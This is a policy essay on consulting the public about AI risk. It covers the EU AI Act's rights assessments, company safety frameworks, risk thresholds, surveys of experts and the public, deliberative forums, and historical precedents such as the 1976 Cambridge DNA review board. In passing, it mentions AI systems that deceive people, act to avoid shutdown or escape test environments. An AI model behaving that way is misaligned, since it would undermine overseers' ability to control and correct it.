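In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which the EU calls deployers, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. Amendment 413, published on EUR-Lex, required deployers to notify the national regulator and "relevant stakeholders" during the assessment. They also had to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible, and give them six weeks to respond. The amendment named equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, employers' and workers' organisations and data protection agencies, among others. Small and medium-sized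 firms were exempt.

The Parliament's version would also have required a deployer to refrain from using the system and inform the regulator if it could not find a detailed plan to reduce the risks. So the representatives would have given their views while the deployer could still decide not to use the system.

The EU kept the assessment in the final law but dropped the duty to involve anyone in it. The adopted text, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page reproduces, requires deployers to list the categories of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and what will happen if the harm occurs, and to send the results to a regulator. The explanatory text on the Commission's *Recital 96* page adds only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

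The assessment also covers fewer organisations than Parliament proposed. Parliament had wanted nearly all deployers of high-risk systems to carry one out. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, attributes the narrower scope to pressure from the Commission and the Council, the other two EU lawmaking institutions. The final article applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private company that uses AI to choose between job applicants. In July 2026, the EU also postponed its duties for this class of high-risk system to December 2027.

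Mantelero regrets the loss of participation, which he considers contrary to best practice in impact assessment. But he describes Parliament's proposal as a rather limited form of participation, closer to consultation, and notes that it did not specify how much information people would get. He also thinks that assessing effects on fundamental rights requires experts, which is compatible with wanting participation. A lawyer can say whether a lending system threatens the right to equal treatment, while a tenants' group can point out that its members often share an address, so the system might mistake them for one household.

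Even the stronger version would have done little for people exposed to frontier AI risk, because it applied to a deployer putting a system to a particular use. A bank would have asked about its loan applicants, but nobody would have had to ask a hospital about hacking tests at OpenAI, or the public about the chance of a pandemic. Mantelero writes that AI products usually affect only a limited range of rights, but he makes a partial exception for large language models because they might affect any fundamental right. He expects assessing them to take more time. A developer is best placed to do this assessment before the model reaches its thousands of deployers.

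The EU rules for developers make consultation optional. The Code of Practice lists ways to gather general information about risks, including literature reviews, expert panels, interviews with laypeople, surveys and community consultations, and a company can choose a literature review alone. Under the Code, companies should also describe whether and how input from outsiders such as governments influences their decisions to go ahead, but a company that takes no such input can comply by saying so.

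More than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, contributed to the drafting of the Code through the European Commission's consultation. But the Code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, so the participants influenced the procedure without setting the limits on risk.

The Council of Europe's convention is more explicit about the people affected. Its risk-management rules require governments to adopt measures that consider, where appropriate, the perspectives of stakeholders, "in particular persons whose rights may be impacted". Under another article, governments should seek to have important questions about AI considered through public discussion and consultation, again as appropriate. A government could use these articles to justify a strong national law, but it could also claim that an occasional online questionnaire satisfies them.

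| Rule or policy | Disclosure | Outside evaluation | Consultation of exposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code, for developers | Reports to the regulator, with public summaries where needed | Usually required | One optional research method |
| EU AI Act, Article 27, for deployers | Results to the regulator | Optional | Optional |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments decide the details | Governments decide the details | Governments must provide for it "where appropriate" |
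| California's SB 53 | Public framework and release reports | Company must describe its use of it | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | Independent audits | Not required |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Regular risk reports | Outside review of some reports | Not required |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Test results at release | Where the company finds it warranted and feasible | Not required |
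| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Some warnings to governments | At the company's discretion | Not required |

Companies have sometimes asked the public how their models should behave, but these frameworks do not require them to do so before they start training a model or release it.

### Twenty-seven days for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had critical hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September. The EU requires at least 30 days for public comment on the environmental report for a single project. No law set that minimum for Astra, but it is a useful measure of how much time people normally get.

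If OpenAI had opened a 30-day consultation on the day of its announcement, the comment period would have closed on 6 September, three days after release began. Parliament's six-week period would have ended on 18 September. Both dates assume that the company already had a readable account of the danger to publish and needed no time to consider the replies. If it had instead taken 14 days to prepare the account, 30 to collect comments and 21 to read and answer them, release could have begun on 11 October, 38 days later than it did.

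A 38-day delay could hold up security teams that want to use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and a rival may release something similar with weaker safeguards. But power companies routinely wait longer for permission to build things that are far better understood. A developer that cannot rule out critical hacking ability in its own product has a weak case for calling a five-week delay unreasonable.

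Repeating the consultation for every model is harder to defend. If a developer releases four models a year and consults for 65 days on each, it will spend 260 days of the year consulting. If five developers do the same, an association of hospitals will receive 20 technical proposals a year, most of them similar. It will probably stop reading them, or hand them to the one member of staff who understands AI. The companies could still accurately report 20 consultations with the hospitals, even if the association had read few of the proposals.

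Starting earlier would avoid the delay. To finish a 30-day comment period and three weeks of review by 3 September, OpenAI would have had to publish its proposal by 14 July, more than three weeks before it announced its doubts about Astra. It might not have had the test results by then, but even a year earlier it could have asked what it should do if a model turned out to have critical hacking ability.

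### Asking about the limits in advance

AI developers and regulators could consult people on the thresholds and on what happens when a model crosses them, then have specialists test each model against those thresholds. Aviation safety works in a similar way. Regulators set limits for aircraft and airlines have to show that their planes meet them, but airlines don't consult passengers before each flight about the chance of engine failure.

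Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a regulator that used public consultation to help set risk thresholds. The commission invited comments on draft safety goals in the early 1980s and adopted a final set in 1986. One goal was that, for people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than a tenth of one per cent to the ordinary risk of dying promptly in an accident, a limit people can have an opinion on without understanding reactor physics.

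A consultation on dangerous hacking ability could put equally plain questions to people who run hospitals, water systems and software registries, such as how long defenders should have the model before anyone else gets it, what kinds of customer should get it next, and whether the company may test it on a machine connected to the internet. If they answered that defenders need 30 days, the company could start that period as soon as a model crossed the threshold. In Astra's case, a 30-day head start from 7 August would have moved wider release to 6 September at the earliest, a delay of three days instead of 38.

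Consulting people in advance also avoids some of the secrecy. They can discuss what should happen if a model can help make a pathogen, and they don't need to see the test that shows it can. The EU Code already asks signatories to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, so these companies should have some idea when to begin consulting.

The weakness of consulting people before a model exists is that they may answer differently once they see what it does. The model may also cause trouble in a way that no threshold covers. The developer should therefore consult people again if the model has a new kind of dangerous ability or if the developer wants to release it on looser terms. A hospital association could probably manage one broad consultation a year from each developer, plus another when something unexpected happens.

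The more serious objection is that a company can rewrite its thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. Many people exposed to the risk might accept this argument. But if hospitals and security groups had spent months helping to draft the original commitment, they would have spent that time on a protection the company could withdraw without asking them when competition made it inconvenient.

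Koessler and colleagues list preventing motivated reasoning as a reason to set risk thresholds in advance. A company that has fixed its limit before it sees the product will find it harder to persuade itself that the danger is acceptable. Much of that benefit disappears if the company can move the limit afterwards.

Freezing the thresholds would be worse, because the people who set them today know little about the models of 2028. A better rule would let a company tighten a threshold or add a safeguard at once, but require it to consult before weakening either. SB 53 already requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. If the law instead required publication 30 days before the change, and a public answer to the comments, the same document would serve as the basis for a consultation.

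The company still makes the final decision. Anthropic could have published its draft, read a thousand objections and adopted the policy anyway. Consultation on thresholds is therefore most useful when a regulator sets the limits, or at least has to approve any loosening. It is less useful under a purely voluntary policy, but it would still make breaking a promise more embarrassing, because the company would have to do so publicly after hearing from the people it had made the promise to, rather than just post a new version on its website.

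### What experts want, and who was asked

The best evidence on whether specialists would support such an arrangement comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people and 166 took part.

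The experts firmly rejected the present arrangement, in which AI companies alone set thresholds. The statement supporting it averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 98. Leaving thresholds to companies for now and to governments later scored −1.03, and the experts mildly disagreed with leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others (1.08). Their distrust of companies seems to come from concern about conflicts of interest, since the statement that these can influence the process got the second-highest score in the survey, 1.54.

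Most of the experts also wanted to hear from people outside these institutions. Input from the people most affected by the risks averaged 1.04, and input from the general public 0.66. Academic and research institutions scored highest at 1.43, followed by civil society organisations, intergovernmental organisations and AI companies. The difference between affected people and the companies that create the risk, which scored 1.12, is too small to mean much in a survey of this size. The public's score is more clearly lower, and some participants explained that laypeople might lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

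Other answers give qualified support to consulting on thresholds in advance. Experts agreed strongly that thresholds need regular updating (1.47), which is a reason to plan for repeated consultations. On average, they were neutral on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically stop a release (exactly 0) and on basing risk thresholds on the dangers people seem to accept in everyday life (−0.02), the method Starr used in 1969. They mildly supported using a survey of experts' views on acceptable risk (0.63), but were not asked about basing thresholds on what people say they would accept.

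The experts' answers on timing are consistent with existing laws' focus on release. They most strongly supported checking models against thresholds before deployment (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41). Support was weaker for checks during training (0.83) and weakest for checks before training (0.46). Testing an untrained model makes little sense because it has no abilities to measure, but asking people what the thresholds should be need not wait until the model is trained.

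Schuett and colleagues present the results as suggestive and admit that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it had no question about whether they are. The sample is a more important limitation for the question of consultation. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were other AI researchers. About 125 answered the questions on who should contribute. Among those who gave a country, 61% lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. They are sensible people to ask about the design of a threshold, but nobody chose them to represent those exposed to the risk, and their support for hearing from affected people is not evidence of what those people would say.

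The study also included a public consultation, which might have filled the gap. It was open on the OECD's AI website for 67 days, from 26 July to 1 October 2024. That is more than twice the EU minimum for public consultation on a project's environmental report. The organisers announced it in a blog post and promoted it by email and on LinkedIn. They counted 45 participants, though the published list has 47 entries. Anyone could take part, and one person gave the name Herp Derpingson. But the list also includes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who also took part in the expert survey, and people on the list wrote two of the three papers that participants recommended most often.

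The questions suited that audience. The first was which publications on AI risk thresholds people had found useful, and the second was about thresholds based on computing power. A nurse or a water company manager could have logged in and answered, but no question covered which dangers worried them, how much warning they needed or what level of risk they would accept.

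## Whether people without technical training can be meaningfully consulted

Some experts in the OECD's survey on AI thresholds thought that laypeople might know too little to contribute much. This doubt is reasonable, because someone who cannot tell whether a model could break out of its test environment cannot tell how dangerous the test is, and may worry about the wrong risks or not worry at all.

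Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024), in *Atlas of AI Risks*, asked 40 Americans with an interest in technology to write to a regulator about facial recognition, which is far more familiar than frontier AI, listing its risks, its benefits and ways to make it safer. Together they identified 22 uses, 18 realistic risks and eight realistic benefits. They hardly mentioned technical failures or problems in how people use the systems, which are the most common sources of recorded incidents. In *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025), by the Australian foundation Minderoo, focus group participants understood very little about how AI works and barely distinguished chatbots from agents.

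Specialists can't simply supply the missing answers, because they disagree. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, while estimates from AI researchers and company heads range from 2% to 25%. Noetel is also the corresponding author of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, many of these risks could have catastrophic outcomes, but a layperson still can't tell from this which percentage to believe. The people who gave these estimates may also have had different events in mind.

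People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recounts an objection from sociologists that public opinion is an artefact of polling, because pollsters choose the questions and mix informed answers with uninformed ones. Teaching people about the subject first may only replace the pollster's influence with the teacher's, in which case a developer that consults them would mostly hear the teacher's views.

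### Which questions need an expert

The usual reply is that only some of the questions in a consultation are technical, such as how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen. The non-technical questions include how much of that risk a new medicine would justify, and whether people who may never receive the medicine should share the risk.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, would have the public decide the acceptable failure rate and engineers then show that a system meets it. The proposal compares the public's role to the process that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. That precedent is odd because the proposal itself describes the process as one of expert consensus.

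Developers currently often state no risk limit for people to discuss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one developer's framework, only descriptions of dangerous abilities that implied one. The reviewers wanted the company to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

The division between facts and values is useful, but it fails when evidence is limited. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated hospital network in one test out of ten. A developer that wrongly calls the model dangerous makes customers wait for nothing, but one that wrongly calls it safe may leave a real hospital without its computers. Evaluators make a value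 judgement when they choose between these errors, and they make it before the public sees any results.

People without scientific training also know relevant facts. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials restricted the sale of sheep from the Cumbrian hills and expected to lift the ban within about three weeks. They based this on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but plants kept taking it up from the acid, peaty soil of the hills, and the last restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had also disregarded what farmers knew about the land and how their sheep grazed. Similarly, a ward nurse may know better than any AI researcher how long her patients would be safe without electronic records.

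Mistakes about facts can also distort value judgements. A man might accept some risk from a general-purpose model because he hopes it will cure his daughter's illness, then change his mind on learning that a specialised model could do the same research. A developer therefore has to show people the estimates when it asks about their values, including where an expert's judgement filled a gap in the evidence.

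### Surveys of acceptable risk

The University of Queensland study, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, comes closest to asking people how much catastrophic risk they would tolerate. According to Noetel, 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel uses these results to argue for AI-specific regulation in Australia.

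As Noetel summarises it, the delay question includes what people gain by waiting but not what they lose. The loss could be large. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save an expected 360 million of the 8 billion people alive. About 600 million people will die of other causes in ten years, so the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented only if advanced AI could have prevented over 60% of those 600 million deaths. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity instead, the break-even point falls to 6%. A respondent may be right to support the delay in both cases, but the question she is answering differs greatly between them.

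One of the researchers acknowledged this problem in an online discussion of an earlier round, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*. He did not know whether making the trade-offs more prominent in the survey would have changed the answers.

Other Australian polls give different impressions of public opinion. In October 2025, Roy Morgan asked 1,413 people by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. Someone who thought the chance was 1% could reasonably have given either answer. The Lowy Institute found in 2026 that 64% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. Neither result contradicts the support for a delay, because the Queensland researchers supplied the 5% risk.

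In the United States, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, best illustrates how wording affects answers. It was published by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation of advanced AI. Respondents came from online panels that people join voluntarily, and were asked about government oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The description of the mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from making bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative left responsibility for illegal activity with users. Support for the standards might well have been lower with a less favourable description.

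Support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative. When the alternative was allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but this fell to 38% when the alternative included safety, transparency and job protections. A campaigner could therefore truthfully claim that most voters want a ban or that most do not. Only 6% preferred unregulated data centres to regulated ones, which is a more informative result.

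The highest figures in the poll came from statements that people could simply agree with. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, which is two claims in one. People tend to agree with survey statements, and hardly anyone objects to an off switch when nobody mentions its cost or whether it would work.

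The Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents first read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, each noting that supporters expect many benefits and critics warn of serious risks. Sixty-four percent thought either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should first confirm that they can make it safe and control it. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

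The pollsters also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do, and those who knew more were more worried. Among people with high scores, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This doesn't settle whether fear of AI comes from ignorance, because the test partly measured fear. It gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes those things has more reason to worry. People with other kinds of knowledge leaned the other way. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

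*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted in October 2025. The University of Wisconsin–Madison funded the work with money from its patent foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and a research institute. None of these funders is campaigning on AI, though a university has a general interest in public support for research. The description of AI respondents read mentioned self-driving cars, photo applications and medical research, but no catastrophe.

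Nearly half (48.6%) of the Americans surveyed by Eom and colleagues thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves. About 61% supported AI research, and half disagreed with the statement that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. Respondents were also asked how much of the future debate on AI policy should concern science and how much the public's values. On average, they gave 57% to science and 42% to values. This suggests that Americans don't want to leave the debate to experts alone but still consider technical facts important.

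Two surveys produced opposite results even on the simple question of whether older or younger people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the Wisconsin survey, the youngest adults were the most likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society, at 57%, and the oldest were the least likely, at 44%. Both the samples and the questions differed, and a young person can be excited about AI while considering it dangerous.

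A regulator can learn from these surveys that few people want AI companies to operate without rules, but not where to set a risk threshold.

### What a number like 1% can mean

Half of the Australians surveyed rejected a 1% risk of catastrophe even in exchange for enormous benefits. A developer that believes it is taking such a risk can't assume the public would approve. But the survey does not show that the other half consented, or that more people would accept a 0.9% risk.

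Interpreting the answer further requires knowing whether people were reacting to the number or just to the word "catastrophic". In a 1993 American study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have pictured a dying bird and said what they would pay to prevent that, whatever the number of birds. Researchers could check for the same problem by asking three separate groups whether they would accept a catastrophic risk, set at 1% for one group, 0.1% for another and 0.01% for the third. If about half of each group refused, 1% would mean little as a limit.

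A question that gives a risk as a percentage must also state the period it covers and what it applies to. A 1% chance each year adds up to nearly 40% over 50 years. A 1% chance from each new model adds up to about 18% after 20 models. One in a million per year becomes about one in 20,000 over 50 years. Someone who would accept one of these risks might not accept the others, and the results of a survey that omits the period can't show which ones people would accept.

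Noetel reports that 94% of the Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. For AI to cause no more deaths than that on average, the yearly chance of an accident that killed everyone would have to stay below about one in 53 million. No existing test could confirm this. Yet only half the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, so at least four in ten expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse that risk. They may not have been confused, because the second question offered them something in return for the risk. They probably also took "as safe as flying" to mean that AI should be very safe and that somebody independent should check it.

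A one-in-a-million risk is hard to imagine. It can help to compare it with one person's chance of dying in a crash on a 250-mile drive, which is roughly the same. But this comparison is misleading for a shared catastrophe, because a driver's death leaves the rest of the world intact. When the risk is shared, people can give more useful answers about the conditions they would set, such as which independent checks they want and how long they would wait for them. An engineer can then work out what risk would remain.

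### What changes when people learn first

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had time to study a question. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers poll a random, representative sample and give people balanced reading material. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take a second poll. Studies have found that participants become measurably better informed and that average opinions often change substantially.

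To know whether learning caused the change, researchers also need a comparison group that answers both polls without taking part. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with such a group. Participants discussed using AI to place refugees, assign people to a welfare-to-work programme and inform parole decisions. Overall, they supported these uses more after learning about them. That is good evidence that the event changed opinions, though a biased teacher could also have increased both knowledge and support.

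Participants in a Meta forum on generative AI read background materials and a list of pros and cons, then alternated between small groups and sessions with experts. The forum's comparison group had about 1,000 people. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Their greater familiarity with the technology is a start, but someone can use a chatbot every day without understanding the risks of an autonomous agent.

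In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became open to it if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. People could reach this sensible condition without knowing how a model works. But they were discussing protection for the user, and requiring the user's approval would not protect a stranger whose computer the agent attacks.

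People do not adopt every opinion they hear. At a December 2024 workshop in Taiwan on AI regulation, described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 70% of participants kept their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites a study in which statements backed by reasons changed more minds than statements without reasons, and another in which personal experiences had a significant effect.

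In 2017, the South Korean government asked a panel of 471 citizens to deliberate on whether it should finish two partly built nuclear reactors. They studied materials from both sides and met for a three-day session. At the start, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. When the organisers asked everyone to choose at the end, 59.5% were for finishing. Among those who had taken a side at the start, 57% had wanted to finish, so the overall balance hardly moved. The main change was that undecided people formed an opinion.

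*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used records from the Korean panel to test whether AI models could play the citizens, which developers might hope would be a cheaper way to get the same result. The simulated citizens matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

### An hour at Harvard

There is less evidence on what happens when people learn about extinction risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

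About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points, and none of them lowered their estimate. The average among the ten self-described experts fell by four points, but two people accounted for that drop. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer.

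The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was already far more worried than most people before it began. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The study had no comparison group. Its second survey immediately followed the talk, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Soares was the main speaker and an author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge several limits, including the self-selected audience, the single speaker and the social pressure to report more concern after such a talk.

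They measured opinion and confidence but did not test knowledge. Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. The increase might reflect understanding, or the effect of hearing one fluent speaker. No one could tell which from a consultation that measured only opinion and confidence.

Opinions moved in different directions in these studies, which fits the worry about teachers. Opinions of AI improved in the study by Arnesen and colleagues, and Arnesen, Tai and Serban's *Deliberation and AI Optimism* refers to earlier findings that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. Views became more negative at Harvard and in Minderoo's focus groups. But the participants were also discussing different things. Someone could learn both that an algorithm can help place refugees sensibly and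 that a far more powerful system might be dangerous.

### The Cambridge board of 1976

The best precedent for laypeople judging an uncertain danger comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert genes from one organism into another. Biologists disagreed about whether this could create a dangerous new microbe. Some Harvard scientists opposed the laboratory, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause.

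The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and asked them whether recombinant DNA research could harm public health in the city. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating oil business. The others included a former city councillor, a community activist, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science. Some members therefore had technical training, but none worked on recombinant DNA.

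The board's members met about twice a week from late August and spent around 100 hours on hearings and discussion. They had to learn the basic biology first. Scientists on both sides gave evidence, and members visited laboratories. They also staged a mock trial, with the board as the jury, in which opposing scientists presented their cases and questioned each other. Unlike separate lectures, the trial let members see which claims held up when a knowledgeable opponent attacked them.

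In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than federal guidelines required. Laboratories would have to train their staff and write safety manuals. They would also have to confirm that they were using the intended weakened strain of bacteria, test it for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any bacteria had survived in workers' intestines. A city committee would oversee the work, and the universities' own safety committees would include a member of the community. The council passed a law along these lines in February and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

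The biologists could not settle how likely an accident was, so neither could the board. Instead, it asked what evidence would show that the scientists' reassurances were wrong, and required someone to look for it. People consulted about AI could do the same, even though they can't calculate the chance that an agent will escape from a test. They can ask who would notice an escape and how quickly, and insist on a drill.

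The disasters people feared did not happen, and federal officials began to relax their guidelines in 1978. In hindsight, the extra precautions were probably stricter than necessary, but they did not drive the industry away. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

The board is only one case, and its circumstances were favourable. It had a single laboratory to consider, existing guidelines to build on and experts at two nearby universities. It also had time, because the research was on hold. In its report, the board argued that the pursuit of knowledge does not justify exposing the public to risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept that risk, a principle that depends on someone informing them.

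### Paying for independent advice

Capacity-building means giving people the time, money, teaching and advisers they need to judge a proposal. Governments already pay for it in other fields, where it costs little compared with the proposed projects.

Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up heavily contaminated land. Since 1986, the law has let a community group near a Superfund site apply for a technical assistance grant, initially of up to $50,000, to hire its own adviser. The adviser reads the studies, explains them to residents and helps them respond. The group normally has to contribute 20% of the cost, and can count volunteers' time towards its share. It can't spend the grant on lawsuits or on collecting new samples, so an adviser may suspect that a well is polluted without being able to test it. An adviser on AI risks who can read a company's test results but can't run a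 test would have the same limitation.

Canada funds public participation in project assessments. The Berger pipeline inquiry arranged about C$1.8 million for this in the 1970s, and a 2019 law requires the federal assessment agency to run a participation funding programme. The money can pay for travel and expert advice, so a small community does not have to rely entirely on the developer's consultants.

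Sweden has used money from the nuclear industry to help people exposed to its risks get expert advice. Nuclear power companies pay fees into a national waste fund, and municipalities under consideration for a waste repository have used money from it to hire experts and inform residents. From 2005, environmental groups could also apply, and received a few million kronor a year in total. One group helped publicise research suggesting that the copper canisters for the waste might corrode faster than the industry expected. In 2018, an environmental court told the government that it needed more evidence about the canisters. The industry supplied more, and the government approved the repository in 2022. The critics had made the industry answer a technical question that an ordinary resident could hardly have raised alone.

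### A practical minimum

These cases suggest that to consult people properly, an AI developer or regulator should give them at least two advisers who do not work for the developer and will not be looking for work from it soon afterwards. Participants also need to hear experts who disagree, preferably in the same room. They need weeks between the first session and the final answer to check what they heard, and they need pay, because otherwise only people with free time will come.

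Giving advisers access to evidence is the condition AI companies will find hardest to meet. If a company claims that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, the advisers should be able to examine the tests behind the claim, repeat some of them and ask for others. They may have to keep dangerous details secret, but they should be free to tell participants that a claim is weaker than it looks, and the company should not be able to edit what they say.

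A consultation with 40 people might cost about $316,000:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | 40 people, 8 days, $200 a day | $64,000 |
| Independent advisers | 2 people, 40 days, $1,000 a day | $80,000 |
| Opposing experts | 8 people, 2 days, $1,000 a day | $16,000 |
| Travel, childcare, interpreters and rooms | $300 per participant per day | $96,000 |
| Organising staff | 2 people, 60 days, $500 a day | $60,000 |

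The rates are illustrative, and a consultation in several countries would cost more. Even at ten times the price, a company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford one every year. Smaller developers could share the cost through a levy like Sweden's, which would also weaken the link between each company and the people it pays to criticise it.

The way risks are presented also makes a difference. After seeing how little their first participants could list, Bogucka and colleagues built an interactive guide that showed each use of facial recognition with its risks, benefits and possible safeguards. In a test with 140 people, the guide gave a more balanced picture than an existing display of AI incidents and was easier to use. A language model drafted the content, and human raters then removed errors. A developer could prepare materials cheaply this way, provided somebody independent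 checked them.

### Who chooses the teachers

A biased choice of teachers could undo all of this. The usual safeguard is to have outsiders review the materials, as Stanford's lab did for the forum on AI agents. Civil society groups and academics checked the briefing for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. But the companies involved still had an interest in the topic, and a balanced briefing on how agents should serve their users can leave out people who never use them. Deliberative polls also usually limit participants to options the organisers wrote, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out.

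Campaigners have interests as well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out how to mobilise the public over AI. Messages about risks to jobs and children worked best, and those about existential risk worked worst in every group. They recommend building campaigns around everyday concerns. That may suit a campaign, but a consultation on catastrophic risk can't drop the subject because it is unpopular.

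A better arrangement would let the developer and its critics name the same number of experts, and let participants call others. Both sides would approve a common set of facts, and each would write its own page on any points in dispute. Organisers could also teach different groups with different materials. If all the groups reached similar conclusions, the teaching probably had little influence. If their conclusions differed, the regulator should treat the result as evidence about the teaching, not as the public's verdict.

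Participants can resist spin to some extent. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found in its own deliberative research that people adjust how concerned they are when they learn what someone has done about a risk, but it warns managers that people will probably recognize nonsense.

### Deciding with partial understanding

Even well-taught participants will understand less than specialists do, but other institutions accept this. Jurors decide cases that depend on DNA evidence, and patients consent to operations they could not perform. To consent, a patient needs to know what could go wrong, how likely it is, what the alternatives are and how confident the surgeon is.

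Specialists are laypeople outside their own field. A machine learning engineer may understand how an AI agent plans an attack but not know how a hospital would cope with it. If only people who understood the whole problem could take part, nobody would qualify, and the company would make the decision anyway, with its own values and gaps in knowledge.

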